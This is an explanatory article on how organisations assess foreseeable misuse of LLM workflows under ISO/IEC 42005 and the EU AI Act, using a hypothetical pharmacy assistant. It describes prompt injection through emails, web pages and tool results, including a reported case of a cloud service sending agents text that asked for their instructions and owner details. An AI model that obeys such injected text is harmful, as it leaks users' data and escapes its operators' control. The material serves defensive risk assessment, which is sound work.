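# Foreseeable misuse of LLM-based workflows in impact assessments: prompt injection, excessive permissions, social engineering and unsafe advice

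## What an LLM-based workflow is, and what an impact assessment asks about it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in response to text. An LLM-based workflow is a process in which such a model reads material, writes something or takes actions through connected software. A bank may use one to draft memos about its clients' finances, and a shop may use one to answer customers and pay refunds. People misuse these workflows, sometimes through trickery and sometimes by relying on them for tasks they were not built to do. The organisation that runs a workflow can anticipate much of this misuse and record it in an impact assessment, a documented study of how an AI system may benefit or harm individuals, groups and society. Part of the assessment covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is roughly use that the supplier did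 not intend but that anyone familiar with human behaviour or the connected software could have expected.

Some misuse is prompt injection, in which text makes the model depart from what the application's developer intended. Some is closer to social engineering, in which a person persuades the assistant to do something improper. Customers can also be harmed by acting on wrong or unsuitable advice, even when no one intends harm. All of this does more harm when the assistant has more access than its task needs.

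A hypothetical online pharmacy uses an assistant to handle customer emails. The assistant reads the emails, looks up orders, changes delivery addresses, issues refunds and answers questions about medicines. A software company built it on a large AI developer's model and sells it under its own name. The pharmacy connected it to the order system and the payment account. The assistant answers most emails without staff seeing them, though it can pass a message to a pharmacist.

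### The parts of a workflow

On its own, the model only turns text into text, so it cannot look up an order. The rest of the workflow supplies the model's input or acts on its output.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company behind ChatGPT wants its models to behave, also explains how their input is structured. In the October 2025 edition, the model receives a conversation, which is a list of messages, and each message has a role that marks where it came from. The developer's message holds the standing instructions, such as what the assistant is for, what tone to take and when to hand over to a pharmacist. The user's message holds what the person wrote. But the user role is also a "catch-all for data we want to provide to the model", so a document can have the same label as a person's request. Email makes it even harder to tell where text came from. The pharmacy's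 customer is the user and her email is the request, but the email may contain a message she forwarded from somebody else, and anyone can write to the address.

Retrieved documents are passages that software finds in a stored collection (here, medicine leaflets and the refund policy) and adds to the conversation. Memory is information that the system keeps and can bring back later. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, counts both earlier exchanges with users and outside sources of knowledge as memory. A sentence from a customer's email in March can therefore appear in the model's input in June.

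Tools are programs that the model can call to do a specific job, such as fetching an order or issuing a refund. Each tool uses credentials, meaning the account, password or key that makes the order system accept a request. IMDA calls the range of things an assistant can do its action-space, which depends on its tools and their permissions. It distinguishes this from autonomy, the degree to which the assistant can choose its own steps. An assistant that follows a rigid script has little autonomy, but its credentials can still give it access to every order in the database.

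IMDA's list of components also includes controls (access limits, behaviour filters and human approval) and logs of the assistant's actions. A workflow can run without either, so an assessor has to check that both exist.

### One request, from arrival to action

Suppose a customer writes that she has moved, asks the pharmacy to send her order to the new address, and wants to know whether she can take the tablets with a cold remedy.

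1. The application builds the conversation. It puts in the developer's instructions and the list of tools, then the email, then any notes in memory about this customer.
2. The model generates a message addressed to the order-lookup tool. In OpenAI's format a field in the message names the recipient, and the model can fill in that field itself.
3. The application runs the lookup with the pharmacy's credentials. It adds the result to the conversation as a new message, with the role "tool", and calls the model again.
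4. The model generates another call, this time to the address tool. The order system checks that the credentials allow the change and makes it.
5. The model calls a search tool, which returns the leaflet for the tablets. The model then writes a reply and marks its turn as finished, and the application sends the email.

In step 4, text led to an action, the address change. OpenAI warns that some tool calls have effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Staff can reverse an address change, but only until the courier leaves. The order system checked only the application's credentials, not whether the customer had written the email. A pharmacy could add that check, but the loop works without it.

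OpenAI ranks the messages by authority. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, while tool results and quoted text have no authority, so the model should ignore any instructions inside them unless a higher-ranking message delegates authority to them. This is how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully do so. The application sets the role labels, but whether the model follows them depends on training, because every message reaches it as a sequence of tokens (the word-sized pieces in which a model processes text). Permissions in the order system are different because no wording in an email can change them.

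### Who is involved

IMDA describes a supply chain that runs from model developers through platform and tooling companies to the firm that builds the system, and then to the deployer and end users. The provider, here the software company, supplies an AI system under its own name. The deployer, here the pharmacy, uses it under its own authority. If the pharmacy had built the assistant itself, it would hold both roles. The pharmacy is still responsible when it buys the assistant, because IMDA holds deployers accountable for what their agents do. An agent is an assistant that chooses and carries out several steps by itself. IMDA also advises deployers to specify in the contract each party's obligations on security, performance and data protection.

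The user is whoever writes to the assistant. OpenAI points out that users may not know the developer's instructions exist, and their goals may differ from the developer's. For example, a customer may want a refund that company policy doesn't allow.

The model may also read text from people who are not using it, such as a relative whose note a customer forwards, a courier company that sends automated notices, or someone who wrote a web page. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes people whose instructions the model should give weight to from people whose interests it should give weight to. Businesses that build on the model and their users belong to the first group, while third parties in the conversation belong only to the second. A useful test for any line of text in the pharmacy's inbox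 is whether its writer may give the model instructions or may only expect not to be harmed.

An impact assessment that starts from the list of users will miss some of the people with most at stake, because they never use the workflow themselves. For example, a woman might order heart tablets for her father, who does not use email, or the person now living at a customer's old address might open the customer's parcel.

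### The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42005

In May 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published guidance on impact assessments, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, usually known as ISO/IEC 42005. The 39-page document is for organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI systems, which includes both the pharmacy and the software company. It defines an impact assessment as a "formal, documented process" for considering the impacts on individuals, groups of individuals and societies. Organisations don't need a certificate to follow it, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*.

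CMS places the assessment at design, at deployment and after any significant change. In the final draft of January 2025, ISO/IEC advise organisations to consider a reassessment after a change in the system's intended use, users, data, complexity, performance or operating environment, or in the relevant laws and contracts. Under the draft, the new assessment comes before the change goes live. If the pharmacy's assistant had only answered questions, adding the refund tool would clearly count as such a change. It would presumably also count if the software company replaced the underlying model with a newer one, even though the pharmacy itself had changed nothing.

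The draft allows an organisation to sort its systems first to decide which need a full assessment, perhaps using a shorter version, provided it documents what makes a system high-risk and what triggers the full assessment. The drug company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, sorts its agents by five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels go through a lightweight process, those at the middle levels go through an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go on to an architecture review and, where appropriate, testing.

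ISO/IEC 42005 has a separate clause on approval. According to CMS, the organisation's procedure should specify who signs off and when outside validation is needed, which suggests that the organisation chooses the signatory. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, a table that matches an earlier draft of the standard to the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, puts the approval clause beside the one on allocating responsibilities, under accountability. IMDA describes one such allocation for a report-drafting system at the accounting firm PwC Singapore. A use-case owner confirms that the use is appropriate and remains accountable for it, a technology risk team advises on controls, and the developers maintain the safeguards. At the pharmacy, a pharmacist would ideally be among those who sign the form, because a finance director is not qualified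 to judge advice about doses.

As for what goes into the record, the most detailed public contents list belongs to Standards Australia's *Information technology* (2025), an identical national adoption of the standard. Besides descriptions of the system, its data, its models and the places and languages in which it will operate, the assessment covers:

- Intended uses, which are the uses for which someone designed the system. For the pharmacy these are the order, address, refund and medicine questions above.
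- Unintended uses, for which nobody designed it. A customer who describes a rash and asks for a diagnosis would be one.
- Interested parties, with separate headings for those the system directly affects and for others. The draft counts as an interested party any person or organisation that a decision touches, that believes the decision touches it, or that can itself influence the decision. Read literally, that takes in the fraudster as well as the father with the heart tablets.
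- Benefits and harms, under eight headings: accountability, transparency, fairness and discrimination, privacy, reliability, safety, explainability and environmental impact.
- The impact of failures and, under its own heading, the impact of reasonably foreseeable misuse.
- Measures to address the harms and benefits.

Separate headings for failure and misuse are helpful because both can lead to the same injury. If a customer asks a sensible question and the assistant gives the wrong dose, the system has failed, and better accuracy would help. OpenAI lists incorrect medication dosages among its examples of execution errors. If a customer gets the right dose for himself but gives the same tablets to his child, the assistant may have answered correctly and the harm comes from the use, so better accuracy would do little to prevent it.

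The standard covers misuse only briefly, however. Its clause on failures and misuse begins on page 19, and the clause on measures begins on the same page, so failures and misuse together get a page at most. An organisation gets a heading to fill in, but will have to find most of its method elsewhere. The NIST table shows another gap. It lists no clause of the draft against the framework's entries on third-party software and data, or against any of the entries on managing risks, although the latter slightly understates the draft's coverage, since it has a clause on measures. Third-party risk matters for the pharmacy's assistant because it rests on a model that neither the pharmacy nor the software company trained.

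### Whose harm each assessment counts

The pharmacy may well have other documents about the assistant, such as a security threat model, a data protection impact assessment and an enterprise risk register. They overlap with the impact assessment, and the quickest way to tell them apart is by whose harm each one covers. A stranger might write in posing as a customer and get the assistant to change a delivery address, sending a man's heart tablets to an empty flat.

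A threat model sets out how an attacker could compromise the system. IMDA treats it as a source of specific attack scenarios for the risk assessment, and recommends tracing how untrusted data can move through the workflow. The pharmacy's threat model would trace the path from the stranger's email to the address tool. A threat model mainly covers damage to the system, its data and the organisation that owns them. It does not cover harm to a customer who takes bad advice in good faith, because there is no attacker.

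A data protection impact assessment does cover harm to people, but only harm that comes from processing personal data. EU law requires one where that processing is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment would cover the false address on the man's record and the stranger learning which medicines he takes. It would be less useful where someone who gave no personal details gets a wrong answer about doses.

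The enterprise risk register counts harm to the organisation, such as the cost of replacing a parcel, a letter from the regulator or the loss of customers. Cybernion's *AI risk assessment ISO 42001* (2026), a company's guide to a related standard on managing AI, likewise distinguishes risks to the organisation's objectives from consequences for individuals, groups and society. A misuse that hurts a patient but costs the pharmacy nothing would score close to zero in such a register.

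The impact assessment counts the harm to the man without his tablets in its own right, whether or not anyone attacked the system, leaked his data or cost the pharmacy money. It also counts the benefit to a patient who gets a correct answer at two in the morning. ISO/IEC expects the findings to feed into the organisation's overall risk assessment, and CMS recommends joint reviews, a central store of documents and one person to coordinate them. It makes sense to share the facts, because all four documents need the same description of tools, credentials and people, but much less sense to share one severity score, since a missed heart tablet and the price of a replacement parcel should not be measured on the same scale.

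## What makes a misuse reasonably foreseeable

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI systems, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse in Article 3(13). The term covers any use that departs from the system's intended purpose but "may result" from how people can reasonably be expected to behave or from "interaction with other systems", which can themselves be AI systems.

Product-safety rules have long expected manufacturers to allow for foreseeable misuse. Ladder manufacturers, for example, know that people stand on the top step whatever the label says. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a 2014 guide for people who write safety standards, ties foreseeable misuse to "readily predictable human behaviour". Recital 65, the paragraph of the AI Act's preamble that explains the Act's rule on such misuse, uses the same phrase.

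*AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228) is a draft standard that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent out for comment in May 2026. It is mainly for providers subject to the AI Act. It keeps the Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse and adds in two notes that foreseeable behaviour includes that of "all types of relevant users" and that misuse can be intentional or unintentional. The text may still change before publication, due in March 2027. If the European Commission then cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that systems built to the standard meet the corresponding parts of the Act.

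### Taking the definition apart

The Act's definition does not limit "use" to customers or staff. The draft standard defines a user as a person who interacts with the system once it is in operation. The stranger who writes to the pharmacy posing as a customer is therefore a user, even though he has no account. The man who doesn't get his heart tablets is "affected" rather than a user. That term covers anyone the system harms, directly or indirectly, in intended use or foreseeable misuse.

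The provider sets the intended purpose through its sales material, public statements and technical documentation, as well as the manual. If the software company uses its brochure to invite patients to ask about any symptom, a customer with a rash who wants a diagnosis is arguably using the assistant as intended. If the provider writes a very narrow purpose, some intended uses become misuses, but the problem remains because customers will predictably continue them.

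The provider defines the assistant's intended purpose, so the pharmacy can misuse the assistant too. For example, staff might use its refund notes to decide which customers look dishonest, although nobody designed or tested it for that.

The words "may result" set a low threshold. The assessor first considers whether a misuse could happen, and considers how often only later, when estimating the risk. The draft takes its definition of risk from Guide 51, which combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. The probability includes people's exposure to the danger and their chance of avoiding it. Unlikely misuses therefore belong on the list, with a low probability beside them, so that the assessor still estimates their risk.

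The clause about other systems covers cases in which no person misbehaves. Suppose the courier company's software sends an automatic notice about a delayed parcel, and the pharmacy's assistant misclassifies it as a customer's complaint and issues a refund. The assistant has then acted on a message from software that its provider never meant it to serve.

The draft's definition of "harm" also comes from Guide 51, but it adds interference with fundamental rights and drops damage to property unless that damage can lead to injury or to such interference. Interference does not require a loss, so a stranger who reads a customer's order history harms her even if she never finds out. If a fraudster talks the assistant into a refund, only the pharmacy loses money. This is probably not harm under the draft, which leaves out risks to organisations, so the loss belongs in the enterprise risk register.

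### Malfunction, ordinary use and crime

A wrong dose given in reply to a sensible question is a malfunction rather than a misuse. Harm can also occur when an assistant is used as intended and works correctly. For example, a customer asks where her order is, the assistant correctly names the medicine in its reply, and her brother reads it in their shared inbox. An assessor who looks only for malfunctions and misuse will miss this privacy harm.

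A single event can involve both misuse and failure. A customer who asks the assistant for a diagnosis is misusing it. If it gives him a confident wrong one, it may also have failed, because its instructions were to pass such questions to a pharmacist. Recording both makes sense because each needs different measures.

Whether a crime is a misuse of an AI system depends on the system's part in it. Suppose a pharmacy uses a software company's AI assistant to handle complaints, and a fraudster uses another company's chatbot to write a convincing complaint about a parcel that supposedly never arrived. If he posts the letter to the manager and the manager pays, the assistant played no part, and no change to its design would have prevented the fraud. Under Article 9(3) of the AI Act, providers answer only for risks they can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.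 If he emails the same letter to the assistant and the assistant pays, he has misused the assistant. The chatbot's provider might have to count both versions as misuse of its own product.

So misuse can meet the definition even when the user intends a crime. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the AI Act, makes this fairly clear. It bans providers from putting systems on the market that foreseeably and reproducibly generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the systems have adequate safeguards, "taking into account reasonably foreseeable misuse". This misuse is deliberate, and much of it is criminal.

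### Whether an outsider's injected text is misuse

If a stranger's email contains text that makes the assistant send him another customer's order history, that is prompt injection. Whether it counts as foreseeable misuse affects who has to think about it. The argument that it counts has four premises.

1. The stranger uses the assistant. He interacts with it by email, and the draft standard asks no more of a user.
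2. His use falls outside the intended purpose. The provider built the order lookup to serve customers asking about their own orders.
3. Misuse can be deliberate.
4. Behaviour of this kind is reasonably foreseeable. Anyone can write to the address, and model developers and standards bodies have described the technique in public.

If all four hold, injected text is reasonably foreseeable misuse. The second is hard to dispute, and so is the fourth by now.

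The draft's note supports the third, which also has some support in law. Recital 12 of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* includes "reasonably foreseeable circumvention" of safeguards in foreseeable misuse, so long as it takes no significant technical modification. That recital concerns the ban on sexual images and does not govern Article 9, but it would be odd for the same phrase to cover deliberate circumvention in one article and not in another.

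The first premise is the weak one. It works for a stranger who emails the assistant directly, but much less well when someone plants text on a web page that the assistant reads months later. Whoever planted it never dealt with this assistant and may not know that it exists, while the person using the assistant is an innocent customer who is using it as intended. A defender of the argument can cite "interaction with other systems", since a web server delivered the page, but that is a bit strained for a letter that a customer scans and attaches.

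The rival reading treats prompt injection as a matter of cybersecurity. Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), another draft standard from the same committee (prEN 18282), supports that provision and defines both direct and indirect prompt injection as attacks. In a direct injection, the attacker gives the system crafted instructions. In an indirect one, the attacker embeds them in data that the system processes later. On this view, Article 15(5) is the specific rule for attackers, and the general rule on misuse covers everyone else. Security specialists also have better methods for this problem, such as tests that vary how much the attacker knows.

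This reading easily covers the planted web page, because nobody has to show that the attacker was a user. But it can leave out harm to people. CEN-CENELEC define cybersecurity risk as potential loss or disruption from an incident to the AI system, and a note links it to harm to an organisation. A customer whose order history leaks fits better under the definition of harm in *AI Risk Management*.

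The classification of prompt injection also has legal consequences. Under Article 42(3), which the European Union added in 2026, a high-risk system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products. If injection were only a cybersecurity problem, a provider whose system met those conditions could argue that it had nothing left to examine, but the duties in Article 9 still apply if injection is also misuse.

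The two drafts are more compatible than the two readings. CEN-CENELEC write that the cybersecurity draft sets up no separate risk management system, that providers can consider its findings within the overall process, and that the right level of resilience depends partly on foreseeable misuse. The notes in *AI Risk Management* class cyber threats as possible hazards (potential sources of harm) or as causes of hazards. The committee seems to have expected injection to be considered under both drafts. An impact assessment can likewise list injection as a misuse, along with the people it could hurt, and take the technical analysis from the security team.

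### The Alibaba Cloud case

A case from December 2026 tests both readings. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a developer whose AI agent was running ordinary queries through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. After about an hour of normal use, calls to the computing, database, billing and identity services began to fail. Some returned about seven kilobytes of English text addressed to the agent, with a request for information the queries did not need: the computer's login name and network address, an email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's own task, instructions and tools.

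The developer sent nothing, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. He repeated the requests with a separate program and found that the connection carried the company's valid certificate, which suggests that the behaviour came from the service itself rather than from someone tampering with the traffic. But these checks come from one person's machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

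Alibaba Cloud then acknowledged the practice. It said that its risk controls had reacted to frequent calls made through an agent. They refused the calls and sent back text asking about the agent's environment, to separate suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use. The company promised to use such countermeasures only on conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop sending them as prompts. It has not explained why a single request carrying the tool's identifier got the same response, or said whether it received any data.

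The cybersecurity reading is uncertain because the CEN-CENELEC document describes the threat in two ways. Its definition of cybersecurity for AI systems refers to "malicious third parties". That fits Alibaba Cloud poorly, since the company says it was trying to catch abusers and the developer had chosen to use its service. The introduction refers instead to "unauthorized third parties", which fits much better, because the developer had authorised the company to answer his queries but not to direct his agent. Whether the cybersecurity reading applies may therefore depend on a company's motives, which no assessor can check.

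Under the misuse reading, motives don't matter. The agent's job was to run cloud queries. Handing over its instructions and its owner's details lies outside that job, and it would have resulted from interaction with another system. This reading also doesn't require deciding whether a cloud company is a "user", a word the draft reserves for human beings.

Before that week, few providers would have named a large cloud company's error messages as a likely source of instructions to their agents. But the general problem of instructions arriving in the result of a tool call was easy to foresee. OpenAI's *Model Spec* had given tool results no authority more than a year earlier. Listing misuses by the routes through which text reaches the model would have caught this case, which a list organised by suspect (hackers, fraudsters, rival firms) would have missed. Since the press reports of 4 December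 2026, the specific version has been foreseeable too.

### Who owes what, and from when

The AI Act attaches duties to this definition, but mostly for high-risk systems. Article 9, reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, requires providers of these systems to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. They must identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of intended use (paragraph 2(a)), and estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse (paragraph 2(b)).

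Providers almost certainly have to address the misuses they evaluate, although point (a) omits misuse and paragraph 2(d) requires measures against "the risks identified pursuant to point (a)". Read literally, these points would let a provider evaluate a misuse, find it serious and do nothing about it. However, paragraph 5(a) requires the elimination or reduction of risks identified and evaluated under paragraph 2 as a whole, and it is hard to evaluate a risk without identifying it first. *Recital 65* also applies identification and mitigation to both kinds of use, and *AI Risk Management* includes a clause on misuse under risk identification.

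Under the recital, providers need not give the AI system additional training specifically to address foreseeable misuse, although the legislators encourage them to consider it. This helps the software company, which cannot retrain a model that belongs to somebody else but can still restrict what the assistant can do.

Article 13 requires the provider to pass these findings on in the instructions for use, which must describe known or foreseeable circumstances, in intended use or foreseeable misuse, that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the software company knows that customers ask its assistant for diagnoses, the pharmacy should be able to read about it in the instructions.

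Certain deployers must then assess the impact on fundamental rights under Article 27 before using a high-risk system. These are mainly public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. Article 27 refers to use in line with the intended purpose and doesn't mention misuse. It requires deployers to consider what the provider disclosed under Article 13, so their assessment may omit a misuse that the provider left out of the instructions. Since the 2026 amendments, deployers may also refer to relevant parts of their data protection impact assessment, or copy them in. This saves work, but a deployer who copies too freely will miss harms unrelated to personal data.

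None of these duties applies yet. Most were due on 2 August 2026. A few days before that date the European Union moved them, through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the formal name of the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now apply from:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of the field they serve, such as recruitment, credit scoring or policing (Annex III of the Act);
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of their link to regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I).

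In recital 2 of the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the legislators blame late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Systems already on the market by those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The ban on systems that generate sexual images without consent has applied since 2 December 2026, whether or not a system is high-risk.

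Most business assistants are not high-risk systems. Annex III does not list answering customers or changing their addresses among its uses. Under the 2026 amendments, systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency or convenience also do not count as safety components of a product, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The pharmacy assistant's answers about medicines need checking, because EU medical device law might apply if the software company sold the assistant as a tool for diagnosis or treatment. The high-risk rules could then apply as a result.

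So the AI Act probably gives the pharmacy good definitions but no duty to assess misuse. The European drafts also supply some of the method that ISO/IEC 42005 lacks. CEN-CENELEC expressly allows the cybersecurity draft to be used on systems that are not high-risk.

### How much foresight is reasonable

That leaves the word "reasonably". An assessor could go on imagining misuses for ever, and at some point has to stop.

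The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not limit the search for foreseeable risks to those that were reasonably foreseeable, and it required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) called that criterion unworkable, especially if interpreted narrowly. The European Parliament's draft introduced reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis, which they thought made the value judgements involved more explicit. In the final law, "reasonably" limits the risks that providers have to look for under Article 9(2)(a). However, the legislators did not adopt the Parliament's explicit reasonableness test for reducing those risks, and Article 9(5)(a) refers to what is "technically feasible".

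One way to give the word content is economic. It borrows from the law of negligence, in which a careful person takes a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Applied to foresight, the provider keeps searching for misuses until the cost of a further step exceeds the expected benefit of that step:

search further while *p* × *H* > *c*

Here *c* is the cost of the next step, *p* is the chance that it exposes a new misuse, and *H* is the expected harm that the provider could then avert. Suppose a day of testing costs the software company €1,000. If the first day has a 30% chance of exposing a misuse whose repair would avert €20,000 of harm, it is worth €6,000 and the company should pay for it. By the tenth day the obvious problems are gone, the chance has fallen to 2% and the day is worth €400, so the company may stop. Uncomfortably, this means that the mere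 possibility of a terrible misuse does not oblige anyone to keep looking if another day is very unlikely to find it.

*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes a stricter standard for measures against risk, which safety engineers call "as low as reasonably practicable". It requires a measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk removed. Applied to the search, this standard might well require the tenth day of testing, because the €1,000 cost exceeds the €400 of risk removed, but perhaps not grossly.

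Both tests require a value for the harm, which raises an objection from fundamental rights. Nobody can defend a price for a stranger learning that a customer takes antidepressants. *AI Risk Management* counts that as harm even if she loses no money, and some rights are absolute, so no saving could justify a breach. The company also pays for the testing while the patients bear the harm, and if it chooses its own figures, it can choose ones that favour it.

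Ebers, in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), objects on different grounds, finding nothing in the Act that allows a system's usefulness to be weighed against its risks. Supporters of the economic reading answer that the Act is also meant to support innovation, and that a stricter rule would keep some useful systems off the market. This seems a better argument about what the law should be than about what Article 9 means, because the legislators considered an express reasonableness test for reducing risk and left it out.

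The economic reading is more persuasive for the search itself, because every search has to stop somewhere and whoever stops it is making a trade-off. A mixed method looks workable. It would use numbers where data exist, describe the other harms in words, and have senior management decide and give reasons. The European standard is unlikely to settle the matter, since the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels.

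Whatever the test, a court or regulator will usually apply it after something has gone wrong, when the misuse looks obvious. People who know that an event happened overestimate how likely it was beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A related tendency, outcome bias, leads them to judge a decision by how it turned out. A provider that sensibly decided to stop testing may look careless a year later, and fear of this could make providers too cautious.

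One proposed remedy borrows the business judgment rule from company law. Under this rule, which began in the United States, courts ask whether a director acted in good faith and on sufficient information, not whether the decision turned out well. A court reviewing a decision under Article 9 would similarly check whether the provider had gathered the relevant facts, chosen its measures of risk honestly and written down its reasons.

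Supporters of the analogy acknowledge its obvious weakness. The rule developed for decisions that directors make for their own company, whereas Article 9 protects outsiders, and the pharmacy's patients never agreed to bear the software company's risks. A court that looked only at procedure might also reward extensive paperwork more than a safe product. The proposal is therefore doubtful as a rule of law but sound as advice on record-keeping. It agrees with Recital 65, under which providers should document and explain their choices and, where relevant, involve experts and outside stakeholders. At the pharmacy, the assessors would record every misuse they considered, including those they set aside, with the date, the reason and the name of the person who decided.

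## How to list the ways a workflow can be misused

An assessor's record of possible misuses is only useful if it covers the right ones. Without a method, people tend to think of whatever was last in the news. Published methods start from the people around the workflow, a diagram of how data moves through it, records of what went wrong elsewhere, or a catalogue of known risks. Each method misses some misuses that another would catch.

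### Misuse cases

Software designers often write use cases, which are short descriptions of someone using a system to achieve a goal, such as a customer changing her delivery address. In the early 2000s two Norwegian computer scientists, Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl, proposed writing misuse cases as well. A misuse case describes a sequence of actions that harms somebody, together with the "misuser" who starts it. In their method, the assessor:

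1. identifies what is worth protecting;
2. sets a security goal for each of these things;
3. looks for threats to each goal, by asking who might cause harm and how;
4. estimates the risk from each threat;
5. writes requirements that reduce the risks.

Customers' home addresses are worth protecting at the pharmacy, and the goal might be that only the customer can learn or change her own address. When assessors ask who might want to get around this, they will soon think of a former partner who writes in the customer's name and asks the assistant to confirm where her next parcel is going.

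Participants don't need to read technical diagrams, so the pharmacist and the person who handles complaints can both contribute. But the group can list only the misusers its members can imagine. Although Sindre and Opdahl allow for misusers who do harm by accident, starting from security goals makes people think of deliberate attackers. They would probably miss the courier's delay notice that the assistant mistakes for a complaint.

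### Threat modelling from a data-flow diagram

Security engineers usually start from a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element: external entities (people and systems outside the workflow), processes, data stores, and the flows of data between them. STRIDE, a widely used method from Microsoft, is named after the initials of the six kinds of threat it covers: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For each element, the analyst considers the threats that apply. An obvious one for the pharmacy's order database is information disclosure.

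This makes it hard to skip part of the system, although earlier research found that STRIDE takes a lot of time and that analysts using it still overlook threats. STRIDE also fits language models badly. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests three AI-specific methods on a small company's real workflow, which reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and produces market reports. The workflow's diagram had ten processes and 27 data flows. The paper compares the results with the 2025 list of top ten LLM risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance.

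The method based on STRIDE missed prompt injection, even though the system's main job was to read outsiders' emails. The other two methods found it in all four processes examined. None of the three found excessive agency, misinformation, supply-chain weaknesses or unsafe handling of the model's output. The study covered only one system. The researchers also left a category blank whenever the match was unclear, so the results may slightly understate what the methods found. Still, the methods mostly found threats that were already on their own lists. The exercise was nevertheless useful to the company, and one of its developers called prompt injection "a real eye-opener".

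Analysts can also miss attack paths because of where they draw boundaries. In a healthcare case, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) divides the system into eight trust zones, treats flows between zones as possible attack paths and assumes that flows within a zone are secure. That assumption is risky when a model reads the data. Suppose a customer types a delivery note into the order form. Weeks later the assistant looks up the order, and the note enters the conversation as a result from the pharmacy's database. An analyst who has drawn a single boundary around the pharmacy's systems would consider this flow safe, even though an outsider wrote the text. It is better to mark text by who wrote it than by where it is stored.

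### Incident databases

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collect reports, mostly from the news, of AI systems causing harm. An assessor can search them for systems that do a similar job, note who did what and who was hurt, and check whether the same sequence of events could occur in the workflow being assessed.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a more detailed source for agents. It collects 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026 and codes how each one came about. In 92 of them there was no attacker, and 87 of those led to real harm. Another 199 came from responsible disclosure, in which researchers or vendors report a weakness, and only two of those involved real harm. An assessor who reads only security disclosures will therefore see many weaknesses and few of the accidents. The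 paper reports the same gap in InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for agents, all of which involve an attacker. The researchers declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents, but a finding about accidents does little to promote protection against attackers.

These databases miss some kinds of harm more than others. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes reporting as a funnel. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident. Dramatic harm to a vocal, English-speaking person gets through much more easily than diffuse harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that reliance on the media over-represents large AI companies in English-speaking countries. Slow harms such as growing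 dependence seldom produce a reportable event, as *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) notes of incidents involving children. For example, no database will record that patients have gradually stopped asking the pharmacist questions because the assistant always has an answer.

Incident records are therefore good evidence that something can happen, but not of how often it does. Kumar and colleagues warn against using any of their counts to estimate how often agents fail.

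### The main catalogues

A catalogue is a ready-made list of risks or attack techniques. The assessor looks for places in the workflow where each entry could occur.

In August, OWASP (2026) published the latest edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers models used as part of an application. The ranks below come from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti. The examples apply the entries to the pharmacy.

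| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | Example at the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Text in an email makes the assistant depart from its instructions |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | A reply includes another customer's order |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The assistant can refund any order, whatever the amount |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | An update contains a component that somebody has tampered with |
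| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Somebody plants false doses in the model's training data |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Thousands of long emails run up the bill for the model |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A reply confidently gives the wrong dose |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | The assistant reveals the refund limits in its instructions |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | A flaw in the document search returns another pharmacy's files |
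| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | The order system runs text from the model without checking it |

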